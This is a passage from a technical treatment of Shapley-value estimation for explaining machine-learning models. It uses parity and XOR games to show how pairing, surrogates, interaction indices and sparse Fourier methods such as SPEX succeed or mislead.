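Suppose the inputs in *P* join before input *i* and those in *Q* join after it. In the reverse order, *Q* comes first. Input *i* contributes *v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*) in the first order and *v*(*Q* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q*) in the second. The complement of *P* is *Q* ∪ {*i*}, and the complement of *Q* is *P* ∪ {*i*}. If every coalition has the same value as its complement, the two contributions average to zero. If every coalition's value is the negative of its complement's, the two contributions are equal.

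The even part of any game therefore has Shapley values of zero. *An Odd Estimator*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, builds on this fact and uses it to explain why pairing also works in regression. Pairing separates the fit into an odd problem and an even one, and only the odd one affects the attributions.

For parity with an all-zeros baseline and all bits equal to 1, *v*(*S*) depends only on whether |*S*| is odd. With an even number of bits, a coalition and its complement are both odd-sized or both even-sized, so they have the same value and the game is entirely even. Averaging each bit's contributions over one order and its reverse therefore gives its exact attribution of zero. In two-bit XOR, those are the only two orders, but the result also holds for twenty bits, which have more than 10¹⁸ orders.

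With an odd number of bits, exactly one coalition in each pair has odd size, so the two values always add up to 1. Apart from the constant 1/2, the game is entirely odd, so pairing has no even part to remove. In three-bit parity, only the middle bit of an order contributes −1, and reversing the order leaves that bit in the middle, so the reversed order gives every bit the same contribution as before.

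The same holds for a group of parity bits inside a larger model. In the earlier example of XOR with a dummy input *c*, sampling only {*a*} and {*b*} gave the dummy an attribution of −2. Adding the complements {*b*,*c*} and {*a*,*c*} brings all three estimates to 0 because the XOR part cancels. A three-bit parity would not cancel this way, so it would still affect the attributions of other inputs.

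Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if a game has no interactions above order two, a single ordering of the inputs and its reverse give exact Shapley values, as does KernelSHAP with any *n* − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. For twenty inputs, that takes 38 evaluations plus the empty and full coalitions. This works because the odd part of a pairwise product is additive. For *z*₁*z*₂, where each variable is 1 if its input is present and 0 if it is absent, the odd part is (*z*₁ + *z*₂ − 1)/2.

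They also suggest using this result to test for interactions above order two, concluding that there are none if paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer for every choice of *n* − 1 linearly independent coalitions. Four-bit parity with an all-zeros baseline is a counterexample. Paired KernelSHAP always returns zeros for it, yet the interaction among all four bits is −8. Identical answers do show that the odd part of the game is additive, so the estimate is exact, but they don't constrain the even part.

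### A perfect fit to the wrong answer

Three-bit parity shows how pairing can mislead an analyst who relies on the quality of the fit. Suppose the sample contains two pairs, {1} with {2,3} and {2} with {1,3}. The two single bits have value 1 and the two pairs of bits have value 0, so the regression needs

$$\phi_1=1,\quad \phi_2+\phi_3=0,\quad \phi_2=1,\quad \phi_1+\phi_3=0,\quad \phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3=1.$$

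The attributions (1, 1, −1) satisfy all five equations, although the correct values are 1/3 each. The sample of {1} and {2} alone gave the same wrong answer. The four evaluations provide only two independent equations beyond the fixed sum, because in an odd game each complement's value follows from its partner's value and that sum. The standard error calculated from the residuals is again zero.

The next table compares paired and independent sampling for the same number of evaluations. Each entry is the variance of one bit's estimate multiplied by the number of evaluations, so the columns are comparable and lower is better. The KernelSHAP figures use the plain size rule and the covariance formula for large samples.

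| Game, all bits equal to 1 | Independent orders | Paired orders | Independent coalitions | Paired coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit parity, zero baseline | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 10-bit parity, zero baseline | 9.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 11-bit parity, zero baseline | 9.9 | 19.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10-bit parity, uniform background | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Under a uniform background, the parity game has both an odd and an even part, so pairing helps but does not make the estimate exact. It helps KernelSHAP much more than permutation sampling.

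### When pairing is worth its cost

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples, but they compare *m* pairs with *m* single coalitions, so the paired estimate uses twice as many evaluations. For three-bit parity, the two large-sample variances are equal, so the extra evaluations don't make the estimate more stable.

Li and colleagues give a condition for equal cost. It applies to an unbiased estimator that first subtracts the average value of the game. With *S* drawn by their size rule, pairing lowers the mean squared error exactly when

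$$nD\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(v(S),\,v(N\setminus S)\big)+\sum_i\Big(\phi_i-\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}n\Big)^2>0.$$

*D* is a positive number that depends only on *n*. The second term measures how far the attributions are from equal shares. It is zero for parity, so whether pairing helps depends on the sign of the covariance. In four-bit parity, complementary coalitions have equal values, so the covariance is positive and pairing removes the error. In three-bit parity, one coalition in each complementary pair has value 1 and the other has value 0, so the covariance is −1/4 and pairing doubles the mean squared error.

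If the estimator doesn't subtract the average, the average of *v*(*S*)·*v*(*N* \ *S*) replaces the covariance. Pairing then can't make the estimate worse as long as the game's values never change sign. In experiments with tree models, Li and colleagues found that pairing helped when the values were all positive and could make estimates worse when they had both signs. But this version of the condition depends on where zero lies on the output scale. By this condition, pairing makes no difference for three-bit parity with values 0 and 1, although subtracting the average and sampling without pairing would halve the error.

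The condition doesn't cover ordinary KernelSHAP, but the covariance formula gives a similar rule for it. Pairing lowers the total variance for the same number of model evaluations if the even part of the residuals has a larger mean square than the odd part, with each coalition size weighted equally. An analyst can check this in a pilot run by computing the sum and difference of the two residuals in each sampled pair. If the squared sums are mostly larger than the squared differences, pairing is worthwhile. As before, the residuals are informative only if the pilot has many more pairs than inputs.

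Pairing has worked well on real models. *PolySHAP*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, tested estimators on 15 games with 8 to 101 inputs, covering tabular data, images and text, with 30 explained cases for each game. Its summary tables compare KernelSHAP with and without pairing on 14 of these games, using the same number of evaluations. Pairing lowered the average squared error on all 14, by a factor of 1.5 for a language model that classifies film reviews and by a factor of about 20 for a model of bicycle rentals. Sampling in pairs is therefore the better default unless the analyst has reason to suspect an odd-order parity.

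### Repeats and complete sizes

Drawing coalitions with replacement wastes evaluations on those whose values are already known. With twenty inputs, plain KernelSHAP spends about 300 of every 1,000 draws on just 40 coalitions, those with 1 or 19 members. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, compares this with collecting coupons, where each new coupon is harder to find than the last. Storing the values avoids rerunning the model, but repeated draws still leave fewer distinct coalitions in the regression. Repeats are useful only if each evaluation brings new information, for example from a fresh background record.

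Aanes's alternative fixes the number of different coalitions in advance:

1. Group the coalitions by size and give each its KernelSHAP weight.
2. Calculate how many coalitions from each group an analyst would expect to get by drawing one at a time without replacement, always in proportion to the remaining weights.
3. Round these numbers, and draw that many coalitions at random within each group, adding complements if the design uses pairs.
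4. In the regression, divide each coalition's weight by its probability of being in the sample.

In two simulations on life-expectancy data, this was about as accurate as the method in the R package *shapr*, which draws coalitions with replacement but weights them by their expected rather than observed frequencies. Most of the benefit may therefore come from steadier regression weights, which an analyst can also get without changing how the coalitions are drawn.

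If the expected number of draws at some size exceeds the number of coalitions of that size, it makes sense to evaluate them all. Fumagalli and colleagues use this rule in *PolySHAP* and sample the remaining sizes at random. The random part is essential. Take the earlier model with twelve inputs, of which three form a parity and nine are dummies, with a zero baseline and all parity bits equal to 1. If an analyst evaluates only complete sizes, starting with the smallest and largest, and fits the usual regression, the results are:

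| Sizes evaluated | Evaluations | Estimate for each parity bit | Estimate for each dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 24 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 1, 2, 10 and 11 | 156 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 | 596 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| All | 4,094 | 0.33 | 0 |

These estimates contain no random error, so a rerun would reproduce them exactly. They are wrong because three-bit parity behaves differently in mid-sized coalitions, which usually already include some of the other parity bits. Sampling mid-sized coalitions at random, with weights that account for the sampling, corrects the bias but adds some variance.

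### Polynomial surrogates

Another way to reduce sampling error is to fit a surrogate that can represent interactions. PolySHAP adds a chosen collection 𝓘 of interaction terms to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate. With *v*(∅) = 0 and *z*ⱼ equal to 1 when input *j* is present, the surrogate is

$$u(S)=\sum_i\beta_i z_i+\sum_{T\in\mathcal I}\beta_T\prod_{j\in T}z_j.$$

The regression uses the same weights as KernelSHAP, and the coefficients must add up to *v*(*N*). The analyst then divides each interaction coefficient equally among the inputs in that interaction, as the Shapley value divides the interactions themselves, and adds each share to that input's own coefficient.

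Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the exact Shapley values when all coalitions are used, whichever interactions the analyst includes. A least-squares fit projects the game onto a set of simpler games, and projecting first onto the polynomials and then onto the linear games among them gives the same result as projecting onto the linear games directly. So the extra terms can't change the target, but when only some coalitions are sampled, they can absorb variation that would otherwise become error in the attributions.

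For the model with twelve inputs and a three-bit parity, a surrogate with all terms up to order three has 12 + 66 + 220 = 298 coefficients. Any 297 linearly independent coalitions, together with the fixed sum, determine all the coefficients and give exact attributions. KernelSHAP, by comparison, took about 850 evaluations to reach a standard error of 0.05. The surrogate is exact only because it includes the parity's three-way interaction. A five-bit parity would require terms up to order five, for a total of 1,585 coefficients. With 101 inputs, even a surrogate of order three has about 172,000 coefficients.

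If the sample consists of complementary pairs of coalitions and is large enough to determine a second-order surrogate, KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as second-order PolySHAP. Paired KernelSHAP can also run with far fewer coalitions than the second-order fit needs. Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same equivalence between orders three and four in their *PolySHAP* experiments and conjectured that it holds for every odd order *k* and the next order *k* + 1. *An Odd Estimator* proves the conjecture. With paired samples, adding only second-order terms to a linear surrogate therefore doesn't improve the attributions, and the first useful extension is to order three.

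The third-order terms help more for some models than for others. With pairing, they lowered the average squared error by a factor of nearly 2,000 for predictions of property prices, but only by a quarter for the film-review classifier. With 60 or more inputs, the budget allowed only a few third-order terms, and the gains were smaller.

Too many terms in the surrogate can also make the estimate worse. For a health survey with 79 inputs, a second-order surrogate has 3,160 coefficients, and Fumagalli and colleagues fitted it to 3,174 coalitions. Without pairing, the surrogate's average squared error was 20 times that of KernelSHAP. A surrogate with almost as many coefficients as data points can fit the sample closely and still predict the remaining coalitions badly. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with the two pairs in three-bit parity.

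### Tree surrogates with a correction

Decision trees can represent high-order interactions without a separate coefficient for each one, and their structure allows exact Shapley values. RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues proposed in 2025, fits an ensemble of trees *g* to the sampled coalition values. It then uses the linearity axiom:

$$\hat\phi(v)=\phi(g)+\hat\phi(v-g).$$

The first term is exact. The second is a sampling estimate of what the trees miss, and its error is small if the trees fit well. Without this correction, an estimate can converge to the wrong value as the analyst evaluates more coalitions. In the eight-task benchmark in *An Odd Estimator*, the correction lowered the error on every task, by a factor of 1.4 to 12.

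The same benchmark shows how much RegressionMSR depends on its trees. Its error was less than half of LeverageSHAP's on the health survey, but three times LeverageSHAP's on a synthetic dataset with groups of correlated inputs and nine times on a breast-cancer dataset. *PolySHAP* points out that its tabular games all explain tree-based models, which gives tree surrogates an advantage they might not have with neural networks.

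Parity over many bits is hard for tree surrogates because a tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to represent the parity of n bits. Such a tree is also hard to learn because an algorithm that chooses one split at a time gains little or nothing from the first few splits. If the trees miss the parity, the correction has to estimate it by sampling, so the original sampling problem remains.

*An Odd Estimator* introduces OddSHAP, which codes an input's presence as +1 and its absence as −1. In this coding, a product of inputs belongs to the odd part of the game exactly when it has an odd number of factors. OddSHAP uses trees to find the most important odd products, then fits a regression using only those products. It had the best average rank of eleven estimators, and its error was lower than LeverageSHAP's on all eight tasks.

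With this coding, the game for odd-order parity with a zero baseline is a constant plus a multiple of one product, so a single extra term would make the regression exact. But OddSHAP still has to find that term with its trees, and the benchmark did not include parity.

### Setting the budget

If an analyst can evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions, sampling is unnecessary. Otherwise, a pilot run gives a rough estimate of how many coalitions are needed, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number evaluated. If *m* coalitions give a standard error of σ, reaching a target of τ takes about *m*(σ/τ)² coalitions.

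For 11-bit parity with a zero baseline, 500 coalitions drawn independently with replacement give a standard error of about 0.06, compared with a true attribution of 0.09. Lowering the error to 0.02 would take about 4,800 draws. The game has only 2,048 coalitions, so calculating the attribution exactly requires less computation.

### Checking the estimate

All of the following checks should use the same model output and background, so that any disagreement comes from the estimator.

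1. Repeat the estimate with at least five new random seeds. Attributions that change sign or size between runs indicate that the sample is too small. In three-bit parity, a sample of two complementary pairs gives −1 to one of the three bits, and which bit it is depends on the sample. Five runs would all agree by chance only once in 81 times. If the design contains no randomness, as with complete sizes, agreement between runs is worthless.

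2. Calculate a standard error and an interval for each attribution. The simplest method averages the independent runs. With five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 times the standard deviation between runs, divided by √5, on either side of the average. An interval that includes zero means that the sign of the attribution is uncertain.

Within a single run, an analyst can estimate the error with the covariance formula or a bootstrap, which refits the regression to random resamples of the coalitions. The resamples have to keep paired coalitions together. Both methods can give an error of zero for the two pairs above, but they can also overstate the error. Aanes points out that the ordinary bootstrap still gives a nonzero error after the analyst has evaluated every coalition, when no uncertainty remains. For three-bit parity with all six proper coalitions, the covariance formula gives a standard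 error of 0.38 even though the estimate is exact.

A bootstrap for sampling without replacement avoids this. Coalitions that were more likely to be sampled vary less across its resamples, and those that were certain to be sampled don't vary at all. Aanes tests two such methods, the existing doubled half bootstrap and his own symmetric bootstrap. In his two simulations, the symmetric bootstrap did as well as the doubled half bootstrap or better.

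3. Plot the estimates against the budget. Random error appears as scatter that halves when the budget quadruples. A steady drift in one direction indicates that the design neglects some coalition sizes, or that the surrogate can't represent the game. In the twelve-input example, the estimate for a parity bit falls from 0.83 to 0.68 to 0.56 as the analyst adds complete sizes. Repeated seeds would have missed this.

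4. Compare KernelSHAP with permutation sampling. Both estimate the same Shapley values, so a difference larger than their standard errors indicates leakage between inputs, a neglected coalition size or an error in the code. The two programs may also be using different games without saying so. In the twelve-input example, a single order gives exactly zero to all nine dummies, which exposes KernelSHAP's −0.17 at once. For the overall error, KernelSHAP may still be the better choice. In a test with ten inputs, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired permutation sampling had less variance per sample, but KernelSHAP did better once they accounted for the number of evaluations.

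5. Refuse to rank inputs whose intervals overlap. A low average error doesn't guarantee a correct order: on the games with 60 or more inputs in *PolySHAP*, simpler estimators ranked the inputs better than PolySHAP did, which Fumagalli and colleagues suspect is due to inputs with small attributions. Overlap does not prove that two attributions are equal, so the honest report is a tie that more evaluations might break. With many inputs, some intervals will separate by chance, and a full ranking needs wider intervals than a comparison of two inputs chosen in advance. For three-bit parity at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are all 1/3, so any ranking of the three bits is sampling error.

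## Detecting and reporting the interaction itself

The estimate of an input's Shapley value can be stable at zero even when that input determines the output. More sampling won't reveal this, because averaging removes the variation in the input's contributions across coalitions. The analyst has to examine that variation directly.

### How much a contribution varies

A year after *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations*, the same four researchers proposed a way to measure this loss. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, start from an imaginary admissions algorithm that scores applicants by

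$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd.$$

Here *g* is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and *d* is 1 or −1 for the two departments. The algorithm admits an applicant if the score is positive, which happens only when *g* and *d* have different signs. One department therefore admits only men, and the other admits everyone except men. If gender and department are independent and each averages zero, the coalition values for an applicant with *g* = *d* = 1 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. This is the XOR game, so gender and department both get an attribution of zero. An auditor who took the zero for gender as a sign of fairness would miss that each department selects applicants entirely by gender.

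The zeros depend on explaining the score. If the output is instead the decision, coded as 0 or 1, the same background gives each input −1/4, as in the earlier table for XOR. An auditor could avoid this particular problem by explaining the decision, but would first have to know about the problem.

To build the residual, picture the game as a cube with a coalition at every corner. An edge connects two coalitions that differ by one input, and carries the change in value when that input joins. The residual of input *i* then takes three steps:

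1. Keep the changes on the edges where *i* joins and set all the others to zero. Call the result ∇ᵢ*v*.
2. Find the game *v*ᵢ whose own edge changes, ∇*v*ᵢ, come closest to ∇ᵢ*v* by least squares.
3. Subtract: *r*ᵢ = ∇ᵢ*v* − ∇*v*ᵢ.

The Shapley value is a by-product, because Stern and Tettenhorst had proved that it equals *v*ᵢ(*N*) − *v*ᵢ(∅). If *i* adds the same amount to every coalition, a game that contains only this amount fits perfectly and the residual is zero. Otherwise some of the changes remain. For input *a* of XOR at (1,1) with a zero baseline, the closest game is worth 0 for the empty coalition, 1/2 for each single bit and 0 for both:

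| Edge | Change kept for a | Change in the closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {a} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {b} to {a,b} | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| ∅ to {b} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {a} to {a,b} | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The squares in the residual column sum to 1, which is half the sum of squares in the column of changes kept (2). For *n*-bit parity, the residual's share of the squared contributions is 1 − 1/*n*, or 90% for ten bits.

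A large residual means that the input's effect depends heavily on which other inputs are present, but it doesn't show how. In a game with two inputs, the length of each residual is half the absolute value of their interaction, so AND and OR both give 1/2, although their interactions have opposite signs.

An analyst can also compute the residual of a set of inputs by adding its members' residuals. Kumar and colleagues compare *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ with *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃ at (1,1,1), with independent, zero-mean inputs. All the Shapley values are 1 in both models. In the second model, the residual is zero for *x*₁, nonzero for *x*₂ and *x*₃ individually, and zero for the set {*x*₂, *x*₃}. The analyst can infer that *x*₂ and *x*₃ interact with each other and with nothing else.

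Sign changes also turn up in trained models. Kumar and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For one record, with light at 320 and the hour at 10, the coalition values are:

| Known inputs | None | Light | Hour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 when the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is known. The Shapley value for light is the average, −0.04, and someone who ranks inputs by the magnitude of their Shapley values might drop light from the explanation. The interaction between light and hour is 0.01 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.24 = −0.40, ten times as large in magnitude.

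Under the conditional rule, a residual can come from correlation in the data, even when the model has no interaction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, with a correlation of α between its two inputs. At (1,1) both residuals have length 2α. The analyst therefore has to check which rule produced the game before attributing a large residual to the model.

Computing exact residuals requires the value of every coalition, which Kumar and colleagues say limits them to 20 to 30 inputs. They also leave open whether people who see residuals make better decisions. Simple screening takes less computation because permutation sampling already produces individual contributions. If the game's values contain no noise, any variation in an input's contributions across joining orders means that the input interacts with others.

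The same contributions can show which groups of inputs don't interact with each other. Mayer and Wüthrich note that if a game is a sum of parts that share no inputs, the covariance matrix of the contributions splits into uncorrelated blocks. The converse also holds for unpaired orders. The contributions add up to the same total in every order, so if the blocks are uncorrelated, the variances of the block totals must add up to zero, and each block's total is the same in every order. This check doesn't work with paired orders, because averaging XOR contributions over an order and its reverse removes all the variation.

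Pairing is useful instead for checking whether any interaction involves more than two inputs. If two pairs of orders give different attributions, such an interaction must exist, but one can also exist when the pairs agree, as in the earlier four-bit parity example.

### Splitting the game into its interactions

Residuals and spreads locate the inputs that interact, but an explanation should also give the size of the interaction. The quantities *m*(*S*) from the beginning do this for every set of inputs. The literature calls them Möbius coefficients. For an input of all ones and a zero baseline they are:

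| Function | Each single bit | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 1 | −2 | – |
| Three-bit parity | 1 | −2 | 4 |

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses the standard fact that any game is a sum of simple games, one for each set *R*, weighted by the Möbius coefficients. Each simple game is worth 1 if the coalition contains all of *R* and 0 otherwise. The members of *R* are interchangeable and every other player is a dummy, so by efficiency each member gets 1/|*R*|. By linearity, the Shapley value therefore splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set and adds up each player's shares. A bit in three-bit parity belongs to one singleton, two pairs and one triple, so it gets 1 − 2/2 − 2/2 + 4/3 = 1/3.

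Möbius coefficients depend on the background as much as attributions do. Under a uniform background, the only non-zero coefficient of three-bit parity at (1,1,1), apart from the empty set's, is 1/2 for the triple. The table above looks different, although it describes the same function at the same input.

Statisticians have long split functions in a similar way. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, connect SHAP to the functional ANOVA decomposition, which writes a model as

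$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

If the inputs are independent, each component averages zero over any one of its inputs. Its value at the point being explained is then the Möbius coefficient of the marginal game, so SHAP shares each component equally among its inputs. A generalised additive model keeps only the components with one input, sometimes with a few pairs added. If a model has only one-input components, a plot of each component shows everything the model does with that input.

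Functional ANOVA also divides the variance of the output among the components. For XOR on fair bits, all of the variance belongs to the pair, and the best additive model is a constant. If each bit is 1 with a probability of only 0.1, the two single-bit components account for 78% of the variance and the pair for 22%, although the function hasn't changed. The sum *a* + *b* is now nearly always right, because it is wrong only when both bits are 1. How well an additive model fits therefore depends on the population as well as the function, so a good fit doesn't show that the function is free of XOR.

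The interactions found also depend on the scale of the output. Mayer and Wüthrich's earlier game with value exp(*s*) − 1 has interactions of every order, but it becomes additive after adding 1 and taking logarithms. Similarly, an explanation of a classifier's log-odds may show far fewer interactions than an explanation of its probabilities. No increasing transformation of the output can make XOR with a fixed baseline additive, because such a transformation keeps the sign of every contribution, and each feature's contribution in XOR changes sign depending on which other features are present.

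Herren and Hahn warn against expecting too much from the connection. Methods for estimating ANOVA components come from physics and engineering, where a model may be slow to run but has few inputs. Machine-learning models usually run quickly but may have thousands of inputs, so the difficulty is the number of components to estimate.

### Three indices for pairs

A complete list has 2ⁿ entries, so most reports stop at pairs. The effects of larger interactions then have to go somewhere, and three well-known indices place them differently. All three start from the joint effect of *i* and *j* when a coalition *T* of other inputs is already present:

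$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

When *T* is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient of the pair. An index for pairs averages Δ over all *T*. If a report stops at order two, the total weight on the coalitions with *t* other inputs is:

| Index | Total weight on coalitions of size t | Value for a single input |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(n − 1) | Shapley value |
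| Shapley-Taylor | 2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1)) | v({i}) − v(∅) |
| Faith-Shap | 6(t + 1)(n − 1 − t) / ((n + 1)n(n − 1)) | from the best fit with all pairs |

The Shapley interaction index gives all coalition sizes equal weight, Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small coalitions, and Faith-Shap gives more to medium-sized ones. These weights follow from different axioms. Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency extend naturally to interactions, but Tsai and colleagues point out that together they no longer determine a unique index. The Shapley interaction index replaces efficiency with a rule that derives each pair's value from single-feature values in smaller games. Its single-feature values already add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so adding the pair values usually overshoots that total. Shapley-Taylor keeps efficiency and requires that any interaction above the maximum order be assigned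 only to sets of that order. Faith-Shap uses KernelSHAP's regression, with the same weights and constraints, but adds a term for every set up to the maximum order. *PolySHAP* uses the same kind of regression to estimate single-feature values.

For parity, with all bits equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the values at order two are:

| Number of bits | Shapley interaction index (single, pair) | Shapley-Taylor (single, pair) | Faith-Shap (single, pair) |
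|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, −2 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 0 | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, −2/3 | 1, −2/3 | 0.6, −0.4 |

On two-bit XOR, all three indices agree about the pair. On three-bit parity, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give zero to every pair, because the joint effect of two bits is −2 when the third bit is absent and +2 when it is present. A pairwise report using either index would therefore show an attribution of 1/3 for each bit and no interactions, the same as for an additive game with equal coefficients, and would miss the three-way XOR completely.

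Cancellation makes single Shapley values zero for parity over an even number of bits, and it also makes these two pair indices zero for every odd number of bits from three upwards. Under a uniform background nothing cancels, and both indices give each pair 1/4 for three-bit parity at (1,1,1). A second background is therefore a useful check on interactions too.

Shapley-Taylor gives −2/3 to each pair of three-bit parity, so a reader would at least notice an interaction. But the number presents a three-way effect as three negative pairs, when the joint effect is just as often positive. Tsai and colleagues also have an example in which Shapley-Taylor misses everything. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts *p* through friction:

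$$v(S)=|S|-p\binom{|S|}{2}\quad\text{if } |S|\ge 2,\qquad v(S)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With *p* = 0.2, one person alone has a value of 0, and all eleven together have a value of 11 − 11 = 0. Shapley-Taylor at order two assigns 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap assigns about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, which is close to the rule that generated the game.

Faith-Shap is the better default for a short summary of the whole game, and Shapley-Taylor is better for describing what happens near the baseline. Neither index separately reports interactions above the chosen maximum order. For three-bit parity, raising the maximum order to three gives the triple a value of 4 under all three indices, but an analyst needs some reason to compute third-order terms.

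### Treating interacting inputs as one player

Another response is to stop dividing credit that doesn't divide well. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, put inputs that interact into one group and give the group a single number. With the value of the empty coalition set to zero, two sets of inputs *A* and *B* interact if

$$|v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)|>\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small threshold. Their algorithm tests one input against all the others at once. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others in half and tests each half, and goes on until it reaches single inputs. It merges those with the first input and repeats the process for the enlarged group. The number of tests grows roughly as *n* log *n*, far more slowly than the number of coalitions. Once the groups are complete, each one's Shapley value is simply its value when it joins alone, because nothing is left for it to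 interact with.

For *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃ at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, the result is 1 for *x*₁ and 2 for {*x*₂, *x*₃}, which is clearer than a Shapley value of 1 for each input. The conditional rule also groups inputs that depend on each other in the data. For *x*₁ + *x*₃, where *x*₃ always equals *x*₂, Sivill and Flach group *x*₂ with *x*₃, so they don't have to decide whether *x*₂, which the model never uses, deserves credit.

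Grouping doesn't remove the zero for XOR. At (1,1) with a zero baseline, changing both inputs from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the group {*a*, *b*} also gets 0. The useful information is that *a* and *b* form a group, which a report that lists only groups with large values would omit.

Testing many inputs together can also miss the interaction in parity. With all bits equal to 1 and a zero baseline, testing the first bit of a three-bit parity against the other two gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the test misses the interaction. Sivill and Flach draw both the input and the baseline at random from the data for these tests, which helps. With fair bits, however, a random draw detects the interaction only if the input and baseline differ in both the first bit and the parity of the other two, which happens one time in four. Repeating each test with 20 draws would lower the chance of missing the interaction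 to about 0.3%.

In a large neural network, nearly all inputs may interact a little. A low threshold for grouping would then put them all into one group whose value is the total, and a high one would leave them separate. This is why the threshold belongs in the report.

### Searching for a few large terms

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with their order. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. The values also become harder to estimate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a bound for estimates of the Shapley interaction index from *m* coalitions, drawn with every size equally likely:

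$$\operatorname{Var}\le\frac{\max|v|^2}{m}\,\Gamma_s,\qquad \Gamma_1=O(\log n),\quad \Gamma_s=O(n^{s-1})\ \text{ for } s\ge2.$$

Here *s* is the number of inputs in the interaction. Doubling the total number of inputs barely changes the bound for a single value, but roughly doubles it for a pair and quadruples it for a triple. Actual errors may be smaller, since the bound covers the worst-case game.

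Language models take hundreds of words or sentences as input, too many to list every interaction. But Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, argue that a small number of interactions usually drives the output. One of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", contains two negations that cancel, which is probably the closest thing to XOR in ordinary language. Masking "never" changes a classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX reports the double negative as an interaction.

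SPEX works with Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. They describe the game as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

so each building block is itself a parity function. For parity over any number of bits with a zero baseline and all bits equal to 1, only two coefficients are non-zero, *F*(∅) = 1/2 and *F*(*N*) = −1/2. The function that causes Shapley values the most trouble is therefore the simplest possible one in this form. AND is the opposite case, with one Möbius coefficient and 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because it resists noise. A Möbius coefficient for five inputs combines 32 coalition values with alternating signs, which multiplies independent errors by nearly six, and they report that an earlier algorithm built on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason.

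The search borrows from the theory of error-correcting codes:

1. Choose 256 masks with a structure that makes the Fourier coefficients fall into 256 bins. Coefficients in the same bin add up and can't be told apart.
2. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
3. Run the model again on shifted masks, in which a chosen set of inputs switches between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if it involves an odd number of the switched inputs, so the pattern of signs over many shifts identifies its members. The shifts follow a code that tolerates some errors.
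4. Do this for three independent sets of bins, use the coefficients already found to clear up the bins they share with others, and decode again until nothing changes.

Kang and colleagues set the code to handle interactions of up to about five inputs. This requires roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log *n* model runs, or about 20,000 for a hundred inputs.

SPEX was tested on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Explanations were scored on how well they predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks per example, and for long inputs SPEX did up to 20% better than methods without interactions. Earlier interaction methods stop at about 20 inputs, while SPEX handled about 1,000. On *HotpotQA*, where answering a question requires combining several sentences, the interactions SPEX found matched the sentences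 that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Twenty thousand runs are still too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They first used SPEX on 20 examples each of review classification and image captioning, and found that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, its subsets tend to as well. If three words have a large joint coefficient, for example, pairs of those words usually do too. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they checked the subsets formed by removing one member. The average share of these subsets that also had one of the largest coefficients was consistently above 80%.

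Decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies because they add one input at a time. ProxySPEX masks inputs at random, fits an ensemble of boosted trees to the model's outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full ensemble. Across four datasets, its predictions for masked inputs were about 15% to 25% better than those of LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. It also found inputs whose removal changed the output by over 20% more. Butler and colleagues then applied it to attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They could remove more heads than with LASSO, and found that interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers.

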